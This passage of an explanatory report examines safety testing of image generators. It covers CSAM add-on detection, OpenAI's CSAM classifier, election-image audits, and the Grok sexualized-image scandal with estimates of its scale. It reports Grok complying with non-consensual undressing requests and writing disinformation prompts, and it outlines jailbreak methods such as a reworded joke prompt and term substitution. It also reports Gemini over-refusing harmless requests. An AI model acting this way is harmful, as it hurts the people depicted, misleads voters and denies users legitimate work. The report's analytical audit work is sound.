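An auditor could also train a classifier on the numbers in the add-on file, without running the model. To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. The classifier that used the raw numbers sometimes did better on add-ons trained on unfamiliar collections of pictures. But it could also distinguish between add-ons trained on two collections of ordinary pictures, so it was evidently recognizing features of the collections as well as sexual content.

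That weakness mattered in a test on add-ons from CivitAI. The researchers changed superficial properties of the files without changing what the add-ons did, as someone trying to avoid detection might. They measured performance by the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen adult-content file a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. This probability fell from 92% to 83% for the classifier using raw numbers and went from 92% to 94% for Gaussian probing. The researchers tested only this kind of disguise.

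For the main test, the team gained access through authorized organizations to 18 CSAM add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, without possessing or generating any CSAM. Gaussian probing identified all of them. It also wrongly classified under 1% of ordinary add-ons as CSAM-related for the two Stable Diffusion models, and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev.

The press release describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying CSAM add-ons. That figure is its recall, the share of CSAM add-ons it found, and it comes from small samples. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a method that finds all 18 files in a sample could still miss up to 15% of such files in the long run. That limit falls to 8% for 34 files and 4% for 74. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results should not be read as a claim of near-perfect detection in real use.

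False alarms would be a practical problem for a large site. Suppose a site screened 100,000 FLUX add-ons, of which 100 specialized in CSAM, and the classifier found all 100. At a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, it would also flag about 4,200 harmless files, so only one flag in 43 would be correct. Reviewers could not settle doubtful cases by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as the file's description, its training information and the uploader's account. The researchers also suspect that a few of the adult-content files counted as false alarms really were trained partly on abuse images.

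The method is more useful to a hosting site than to a developer deciding whether to release a new model. It detects whether someone used CSAM to train an add-on, but the developer needs to know whether the model can produce CSAM without an add-on, by combining things it learned from lawful pictures. The method also does not cover harmful abilities that arise when users combine several add-ons or merge models.

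The classifier learned from known CSAM add-ons for each of the three models, and no such add-ons exist for a model that has not been released. A site might therefore have no examples to train a classifier on until offenders had started using the new model. The researchers could have tried to improve the method by searching for inputs that revealed harmful add-ons more clearly, but they decided against it because the search might lead to inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might treat that as intent.

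In July, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) introduced a less resource-intensive method, which uses the main directions of an add-on's changes to the model to identify what the add-on was trained on. It requires no specialized hardware and never runs the model. The researchers recovered the training subjects across several datasets and underlying models, which suggests that auditors can learn from the file's raw numbers if they choose the right features.

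The number of reports of AI-generated CSAM is uncertain. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. WebWire puts the 2025 figure at more than 1.5 million. But a letter published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that the true volume is a small fraction of what lawmakers believe. The misunderstanding came to light after Bloomberg investigated Amazon's reports, which far outnumbered those from any other company. The 2025 total is therefore poor evidence of how often image models produce CSAM.

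### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

Developers need classifiers to detect CSAM that hash matching cannot recognize. Tech Policy Press reports that Thorn and Google supply the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms have disclosed using for this. Companies have had little incentive to publish rigorous tests because there are few suppliers and the data is illegal to possess. OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier on uploads, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*.

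On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM image classifier, which it offers free to vetted organizations. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children helped with the design and gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing. The classifier has a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call the card the first of its kind and say such information helps organizations set detection thresholds and decide when to involve human reviewers.

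The card also showed that the main detection signal found about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The classifier therefore missed Black-tagged abuse images about 2.5 to 4 times as often as images of the other groups. If the test images resemble those in real use, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. An average across all the images would have hidden the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar biases, but the developers of those classifiers publish no comparable figures. The researchers also point out that US racial categories describe people's appearance poorly, so finding the cause of the gap may require better labels.

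### Why offline accuracy and live precision differ

These detection rates come from an offline evaluation, in which OpenAI ran the classifier on a fixed set of images with known labels. Live use is different mainly because abuse images make up a much smaller share of what the classifier sees. If *b* is the share of images that are abusive, *r* is the classifier's recall, and *f* is the share of other images that it wrongly flags, then

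*precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))*.

Suppose a classifier finds 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. On a test set that is half abuse images, 99.9% of its flags will be correct. Now suppose a service receives a million uploads, 100 of them abusive. The classifier will find 85 of those and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless images, so only 8% of its flags will be correct, even though its error rates are the same. A company that planned its staffing or account bans around the 99.9% figure would overwhelm its reviewers and accuse many innocent people.

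OpenAI therefore also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Reviewers would then have about half as many images to examine, and each flag would be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52). This relative improvement doesn't show how precise the classifier is, since a rise from 1% to 2% and one from 40% to 80% are both a doubling.

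Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and their results measure different things. Reviewers at fal, a platform that runs image and video models for other businesses, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A ban depends on company policy as well as on the image, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 72%. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, a measure of recall.

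Precision in live use can be high despite the gap that the offline test revealed. The classifier could miss two in five abuse images of Black children and fal's reviewers could still measure 72% precision. Checking unflagged images might not reveal the gap either, because when abuse images are very rare, even a large random sample might contain none. The offline test is still the better way to find out which children the classifier fails to protect, while live testing is better for finding out how many innocent users it will flag.

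A developer who wants to use the classifier on an image model's output would need to run another live test. OpenAI's evaluation used uploaded images, and generated images may look different from those and be abusive more or less often. The developer could then set a lower threshold for blocking an image than for closing an account or reporting someone to the authorities.

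## Outside tests of products already on the market

OpenAI chooses which tests to run on its image models and which results to publish, but outside audits don't depend on those choices. Outside auditors use the same app, website or programming interface as any other customer. They test all the safeguards together, including parts of the product that model tests often leave out, such as age checks, watermarks and differences between free and paid versions. But because they see only what a customer sees, they often can't tell which safeguard stopped a request. The company can also change the product during the test without telling them.

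White Circle's RISE study was an outside audit that used an automated attacker and thousands of requests. Many audits are smaller and use requests that ordinary users could write.

### Two rounds of election tests

Several audits have focused on elections. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four image generators and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests. Midjourney, one of the four, adopted a policy against such images, but *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reported that Midjourney still produced misleading images of US and European politicians.

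The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran its own test in the spring of 2026 and repeated it in October. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, explained the original design in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*:

1. The team chose false claims that return at every election, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud.
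2. They asked the major chatbots how to make fake evidence for these claims convincing. All of them helped.
3. They asked for 100 prompts that would work in any image generator. Most chatbots refused because this would spread disinformation, but Grok wrote all 100.
4. They entered the prompts into the image generators.

All six generators produced fake election material, including pictures of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some added government seals or real officials that nobody had requested. With 100 prompts, even a fairly good generator that let through only 3% would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. Norden's account suggests that these six were worse, since he says every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items.

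When the Brennan Center reran its prompts in October, only one company had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). The table adds details from *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) and *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026).

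| Product | First test | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes. The slower mode would make a federal memo only with a "fictional" label, which the fast mode then removed. | Answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. The slower mode refused to make the memo at all. |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures. | Made more realistic pictures with no visible watermark. An invisible one remained. |
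| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting. | Made the order, with some garbled text. |
| The other three | Made fake election material. | Changed little. |

The headline "more willing than ever" overstates these results, which show two products getting worse, one getting better and three staying about the same. The evidence for the three changes differs in strength. ChatGPT's switch to cartoons was consistent across the election-fraud prompts, so it is unlikely to be chance. The missing watermark is a design change, so a few pictures are enough to confirm it. The change in Meta AI involves a single prompt and could be chance. If Meta AI made the fake order half the time in both months, there would be a one-in-four chance of a refusal in April and a success in October.

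The retest also doesn't show why ChatGPT improved. The Brennan Center contacted the major AI companies when it published its first results in August, and OpenAI released a new image model in September. Either could have led to the improvement, as could separate preparations for the midterm elections.

Another October test was much less favorable to OpenAI. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), the company's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells safety services for AI, tested embarrassing falsehoods about candidates, whereas the Brennan Center tested falsehoods about voting. A safeguard that recognizes ballots and official memos could work well against false images about voting and do nothing to stop those about candidates.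 In Choi and Seo's study, OpenAI's models blocked every political request in its original wording. One company's products can therefore look strict or lax depending on which political images the tester requests.

The findings on Google are more consistent. Columbia Journalism Review reported a test in which six generators were asked to place 15 public figures at a protest. Gemini went from one of the most restrictive products to a permissive one after Google released a new image model in October 2025. NewsGuard then asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false news claims, and it produced images for all 30 on the first attempt. Each test was small and used prompts the testers had picked, but together with the Brennan Center's retest they make it likely that Google's safeguards for political images had become looser.

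Losing the visible watermark matters more when people share a picture without checking it than when someone is determined to deceive, because NewsGuard found the mark easy to crop out. The invisible mark helps only viewers who have a tool to read it, and asking a chatbot is not a reliable substitute. When Brennan Center researchers showed chatbots AI-generated election pictures, most of the chatbots failed to identify them as AI-generated, including some pictures that the same chatbot had made.

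### Why refusal rates can mislead

Counting refusals does not fully summarize the Brennan Center's tests, because some products neither refused nor fully complied. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead, but Gemini added the ballots when the testers gave it the picture. ChatGPT also partly refused, offering a labeled memo, but dropped that restriction when the testers switched modes.

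In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) measured how misleading a refusal rate can be. The Princeton researchers turned 200 news headlines about eight US politicians into prompts, wrote a second version of each, and sent all 400 to three services every week for 18 weeks, a total of 7,200 requests per service.

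| Service | Requests blocked | Other treatment of politicians' names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL-E 3) | 17.0% | Removed the name from almost every prompt it did not block |
| Stability AI | 14.8% | None found |
| StarryAI | 0% | None found |

OpenAI and Stability AI refused about the same share of requests, but OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it accepted. Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still named a politician. That was roughly 60 of the 7,200 requests, compared with more than 6,000 that Stability AI accepted with the name intact.

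Stability AI's average also doesn't show a sudden change in blocking. Two weeks before the election, with no clear change in its published policy, the share of prompts it blocked jumped 85-fold to about 64%, from about 3 of the 400 prompts to more than 250. The stricter blocking ended two weeks after the election. An auditor who tested the service only once would have found it almost unrestricted in September but severe in early November.

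Wording and chance also affected the results. When OpenAI's service blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time. Across all the services, only three prompts were blocked in every week of the study. An audit that sends each prompt once, as many do, can therefore give a fair impression of a product's overall behavior but is weak evidence of how the product will handle any particular request.

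These figures measure how restrictive the services were, not how safe they were. Many of the prompts described ordinary events such as campaign rallies, and blocking those protects nobody. The study's design is still a good model for later audits, because sending the same prompts every week lets auditors tell a lasting change from a single odd result.

### A reported flaw and two attempts to fix it

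Mindgard, the British company that got violent and sexually explicit pictures from ChatGPT, looked for one serious weakness instead of measuring a rate. It used a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt, which did not name any such subject. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline describes what followed:

1. In May 2026, Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI and received only an automated reply.
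2. OpenAI then appeared to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block.
3. In June, the BBC contacted OpenAI, which said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt."
4. The researchers made further small changes to the prompt, and ChatGPT again produced disturbing pictures.

The stronger safeguards came between two and a half and seven weeks after the first report, and only after a journalist asked about it. OpenAI told the BBC that it has several layers of image protection and combines automated systems with human review. It was also still adding measures against the prompt.

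Mindgard had earlier shown that ChatGPT could create nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard then showed the BBC another such image, made with a different method. In both this case and the one above, OpenAI seems to have blocked the reported technique but not a closely related one.

The reports leave out the most useful number, how often the prompt worked before and after each fix. If the success rate had fallen from 50% to 2%, OpenAI could accurately say that it had strengthened its safeguards, and Mindgard that the attack still worked. Mindgard sells red teaming, so alarming results bring it business. That is a reason to be cautious about its prediction that more testing would have produced worse material, since it did not do that testing. It is little reason to doubt the pictures themselves, some of which BBC journalists saw.

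In July, Mindgard reported that the technique also worked on Grok. Axios journalists tried the prompt, and Grok refused every time, according to *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Mindgard had shared a video of the prompt working the previous weekend and said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, did not respond to a request for comment.

The two accounts could both be true. If the prompt worked on one attempt in 20, a journalist who tried it ten times would have a 60% chance of being refused every time. SpaceXAI could also have blocked the prompt between the video and the journalists' attempts. Someone would have to make many more attempts on a known date to tell these explanations apart.

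What counts as a failure is also less clear for Grok. OpenAI's rules prohibit erotica and extreme gore outside contexts such as news, science and art. xAI warns in Grok's terms that suggestive or coarse requests may lead to sexual or violent responses. Mindgard requested neither sex nor violence, so the pictures would surprise a user of either product. But some that broke OpenAI's rules might have been acceptable under Grok's.

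### Testing Grok as a teenager might use it

For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested what an ordinary teenager could get from Grok, so its testers avoided sophisticated attacks. They set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried the mobile app, the website and the Grok account on the social network X. They used free and paid accounts, and in the app they sometimes gave a false age.

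This approach exposed weaknesses in how the company built the product around the image model. The website did not check ages, and the app accepted whatever age the user entered. The Grok account on X had looser content rules than the app, and its replies could appear in public. A developer could test the model itself thoroughly and still miss all of these problems.

The testing ran from November 2025 to January 22, 2026, including the weeks when xAI, then Grok's developer, was responding to a public outcry over sexualized pictures of real people. On January 9 xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, and on January 15 it restricted the Grok account's ability to edit pictures of real people. Common Sense Media's testers still found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes, even with a free account.

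That is good evidence that the restrictions were incomplete when xAI introduced them. The assessment describes Grok's behavior as of January 16, one day after the second restriction, so it is weak evidence of how they performed later. The testers did not report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their work. They rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable," but that rating also reflects its handling of mental health, its erotic companion characters and press reports of misuse.

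### What a test before release could have found

Most of the election failures would have been easy to find. The false claims were old and well known, and the generators illustrated them without elaborate attacks. A developer could run the Brennan Center's 100 prompts on a new version in a day. Sending the same prompts to ChatGPT's fast and slow modes would have shown that one removed the label the other kept. OpenAI had fixed this inconsistency by October, about two months after the Brennan Center published its findings, and the fix still worked when the researchers tried again.

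Meta could have caught a change like the one in its product by keeping a list of requests that earlier versions refused and sending each one several times to every new version. Grok's problem with photos of real people was even easier to detect. Common Sense Media's testers produced revealing deepfakes without specialized skills, and a developer could have run the same test with photos of consenting adults.

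Finding that a generator will make a certain picture is of little use if the developer has no rule against it. When the Brennan Center's researchers asked Grok for disinformation prompts, it replied that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Google presumably removed the visible watermark on purpose. More testing would not have changed either outcome unless the company had first decided it was unacceptable.

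It is harder to say whether testing before release would have caught the weakness Mindgard found. The discovery began with a joke that users were already sharing, so OpenAI could hardly have tested that exact wording before release. It could have tested other requests that leave the subject of the picture open, but those might not have revealed the same weakness. The failure of the first fix was much more predictable. OpenAI knew the successful prompt by then and could have tried hundreds of variations before relying on the block.

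Other problems depend on what happens outside one company's product. Runway could not have tested its substitution of ordinary mail against every editing tool a user might try next, although Google could have checked whether Gemini would add ballots to a suspicious scene. A short test could have shown that Grok would undress people in photos, but not how many users would ask it to or how quickly they would copy one another once the results appeared publicly on X.

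## What happened after flawed image tools were released

In the last days of 2025, many people on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could estimate how many sexual pictures a poorly protected image model produced in real use.

### From a new feature to restrictions

xAI had been moving toward sexual content for months. In August 2025 it gave Grok's website a "spicy" mode for adult material, and in December it built image editing into X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why the second change mattered so much. Previously, someone who wanted a fake sexual picture of a real person had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photo, make the picture in private and then distribute it somewhere else. On X, a user could reply to a stranger's post with a short instruction, and Grok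 would edit the photo and publish the result in the same thread.

Such requests became more common through December. According to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Grok's account posted an apology on December 28 for sexualized images of two young girls. The chatbot's apology was not a company statement, and the feature stayed on.

On December 31 Elon Musk, who ran xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before. A post from Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards," according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's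 images* (Fatimah, 2026), published on January 3. That day Musk warned users that anyone making illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. By January 6, governments around the world were criticizing xAI, according to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026).

X then restricted the feature in two steps. On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), it limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. Image numbers fell sharply, but subscribers could use the feature as before. On January 14, X said it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction also did not cover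 Grok's own app and website, where users could make sexual pictures in private.

### Testing the restrictions

Nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, told Grok that the people pictured had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, according to the full text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

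The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 failures. In others, it gave an error message, did not respond, or made pictures of different people. In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results do not cover such requests.

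Grok's public account had improved more than its private chatbot. AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of the account's images in late December and in under 10% on January 13 and 14. X announced its second restriction only at the end of that period, so something else must explain most of the fall. X may have tightened its filters before announcing it, or subscribers may have made different requests than the wider public had. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics did not explain how it chose the conversations, so the finding is evidence that Grok could still make such pictures, but it doesn't establish how often Grok did.

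Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made the most careful measurement of Grok's use after the restrictions. From February 19 to March 27, they collected Grok's most recent public replies at random times and kept the 50,041 conversations in which it had made an image they could still retrieve. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that interprets text and images, flagged 2,643 of these conversations. One researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of all those kept, the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had produced it.

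Consent was harder to establish. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person pictured, and excluding them lowers the rate to 2.94%. Some of the other users may have had permission, though most probably did not. Three researchers independently labeled 200 conversations and agreed substantially but not completely, with kappa values of about 0.73, so a different reviewer would have reached a somewhat different total.

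The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of the cases. If X had monitored accounts and suspended each user immediately after the first confirmed case, it could have prevented up to 687 cases, or 45% of the total. Some users would have returned with new accounts, but they would have needed another paid subscription. Suspensions would not have protected the people in each user's first case.

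### How researchers estimated the scale

The most widely quoted estimate, about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X from December 29 to January 8. It used an AI tool to find sexualized images, which it defined as photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* says the group used both automated tools and manual review to identify people who appeared to be under 18.

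The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, including 101 that appeared to show children. Multiplying each share by the total gives

*12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million* sexualized images, and

*101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300* appearing to show children.

With a random sample this large, chance alone could make the first estimate too high or too low by only about 30,000. The second estimate is based on 101 pictures, so its 95% range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

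Classification errors could matter more than chance. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a news article under that title, reports that the AI tool had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

A score of 95% could mean perfect recall and 90% precision, which would make the true figure about 2.7 million, or perfect precision and 90% recall, which would make it about 3.3 million. Pictures of children are harder still to count, because age is difficult to judge from appearance.

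The definition leaves a larger uncertainty about what the 3 million pictures were. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group did not look at users' requests, so its total includes pictures of invented people as well as edited photos of real ones. It also includes pictures that people requested of themselves. The estimate is good evidence of how much sexualized material Grok published, but 3 million is not a count of victims or of non-consensual pictures.

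Conger and colleagues used a narrower definition. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualized images of women, which works out to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images in their nine-day count. The Times called this estimate conservative. It published no error rates for the models, but its total is compatible with the larger estimate, which also included men and children and covered two more days.

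The earliest of these studies was Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), the AI Forensics report behind the later brief. On January 2 he collected 20,000 images from the previous eight days without filtering for content and used a Google Gemini model to describe each one. The model classified 53% as showing people in minimal clothing. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, enough to confirm a figure near half to within about ten percentage points. He did not describe the collection as random, and he cautioned against generalizing beyond it.

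Gemini also classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone 18 or younger. He checked those by hand and found 30 girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the collection, compared with 0.5% in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample. The dates and definitions differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the number of sexualized pictures of children is less certain than the overall total.

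| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random images, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized pictures of anyone, real or invented | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, January 1 to 7 | Sexualized pictures of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, February 19 to March 27 | An explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

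TechSpot reported an even higher share, 85%, from another researcher, Genevieve Oh. The table's 65% and 3% figures don't reliably measure how abuse changed after the restrictions, because the Delft team counted only explicit requests involving real people and had no data from before January 14. Applying its definition to pictures from early January would show how much of the difference is real.

### Weak policy and weak robustness

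An image model can produce prohibited pictures because of weak policy or weak robustness. A policy is weak if the developer allows the pictures or does not enforce its rule against people who ask openly. Robustness is weak if the safeguards stop open requests but fail against people who try to get around them. RISE's results on GPT-Image-2 are an example of weak robustness, since an automated attacker needed thousands of requests to reach a success rate of about 3%.

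Much of Grok's output in early January resulted from weak policy. AI Forensics notes that users did not need to circumvent anything, because Grok responded to "simple and straightforward user prompts." Reuters' reporters were open about their purpose and still succeeded most of the time. When they sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined every one, so the industry was evidently able to prevent these pictures at the time.

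A weakness this large also takes very little testing to find. If Grok complied with 82% of such requests, a tester who sent three would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. Millions of tests are needed only to rule out rare failures. xAI could have found the problem in an afternoon using photos of consenting employees, and fixed much of it by making Grok refuse to sexualize uploaded photos of real people.

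Robustness became more important once X had a rule to enforce. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents in which users substituted other terms to evade Grok's safeguards. In their own data, three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, and some instructions would have looked harmless without the accompanying photo. A filter that looks for specific words or garments will miss many of these requests. The researchers recommend checking the conversation, the uploaded pictures and the result together before Grok posts anything. Developers would need to test such a check against adaptive attackers to find out how well it works.

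### What former employees said

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for the Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. Someone who worked on the image generator recalled frequent requests to undress people from the spring onward and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That estimate is one person's impression, but it is close to what Reuters measured.

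*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge, cites two more former employees, both anonymous. One said that the company had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as CSAM. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that engineers released changes immediately, for a long time without human review. *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports engineer Devin Kim's allegation that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders. His 2026 lawsuit concerns Grok's safety in general, and he was fired about three months before the image-editing feature came out.

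Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions, and xAI replied to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies." Musk said publicly that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" sometimes produces something unexpected, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. He responded to reports about the safety team by saying "Everyone's job is safety," according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds that he attributed some departures from xAI to a reorganization meant to make the company faster.

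Musk also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate is consistent with this, because its definition included children in swimwear and underwear. His explanation about hacking is much less convincing, because the reporters succeeded with plain requests.

Former employees may have grievances, and readers cannot check anonymous accounts. But people who spoke to two news organizations described similar problems, and after the scandal xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to build systems that detect prohibited content. If the accounts are accurate, xAI's managers would have learned little from a test before release that they had not already heard. The test would have prevented harm only if a bad result had required them to change or withhold the feature.

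### Stable Diffusion and files that stay public

Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion's files to the public in August 2022. The license prohibited harmful uses, and the standard software included a classifier that checked generated images for sexual content. Neither safeguard could be enforced on private computers, and many users switched the classifier off.

The developers tried to correct the problem in Stable Diffusion 2, released that November, by filtering much of the sexual content out of its training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with the older version, and Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. If the model had been available only on a hosted service, the company could have moved everyone to the new version.

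Researchers found some flaws long after the release. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the source of the developers' training images, included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Its maintainers could clean the dataset, but this had no effect on models people had already downloaded. In August 2024, Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users' copies remained available. Offenders also built on the model. In their audit, Suriyakumar and colleagues found 18 CSAM add-ons for version 1.5.

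Most of this happened because of how the model was released. Robustness testing in 2022 might have revealed how little the classifier covered, but it could not have stopped users from removing it. The developers' main decision was therefore whether to make the model public at all, since it could produce such pictures without its filters.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had the opposite problem in February 2024, when a feature meant to make its pictures fairer caused a failure. Image models often draw mostly white people when a prompt does not mention race, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Gemini did this even in historical scenes where it was inaccurate, and users shared pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. About three weeks after launching the image feature, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

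Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, explained the next day that the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. About six months later, it began restoring the feature with a newer model, first for paying subscribers.

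Gemini produced these pictures without being attacked. Testers would have found the error with a modest set of historical prompts if they had looked for damage done by the correction as well as the bias it was meant to fix. Google could stop the failure for every user within days because Gemini was a hosted service, which Stability AI could not have done. The pause also blocked every legitimate picture of a person for months.

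### Real victims and an unknown alternative

Real use reveals things that experiments cannot. No laboratory test would have predicted the fourteenfold jump in Grok's output, which began when Musk drew attention to an existing feature. Real use also shows whom people targeted. Fontana and colleagues classified 81% of the people depicted as feminine-presenting and 23% as private individuals, although the second figure is rough because their model identified public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

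The people depicted also had to deal with pictures that stayed online. The Times reported that one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" on X under a sexualized image of herself. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible, and some remained available through direct links after X had removed the posts. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized images.

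Nobody can observe what would have happened if xAI had waited. If it had used the delay to add the refusals that rival products already had, it would probably have prevented a large share of the pictures, but a delay without a policy change might only have postponed the surge. Some users would have turned to dedicated "nudify" apps instead, but probably far from all, since those apps take more effort and do not publish the result under the victim's own post.

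The limit to paying subscribers is the closest thing to an experiment. The number of images then dropped sharply, which suggests that many users were casual and gave up when they met a small obstacle. But public attention and legal threats were growing at the same time, and some users may have moved to Grok's app, where outsiders could not count the images. Downloads of the app from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to figures that Siddiqui and colleagues obtained from the research firm Sensor Tower.

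## What the law requires before release

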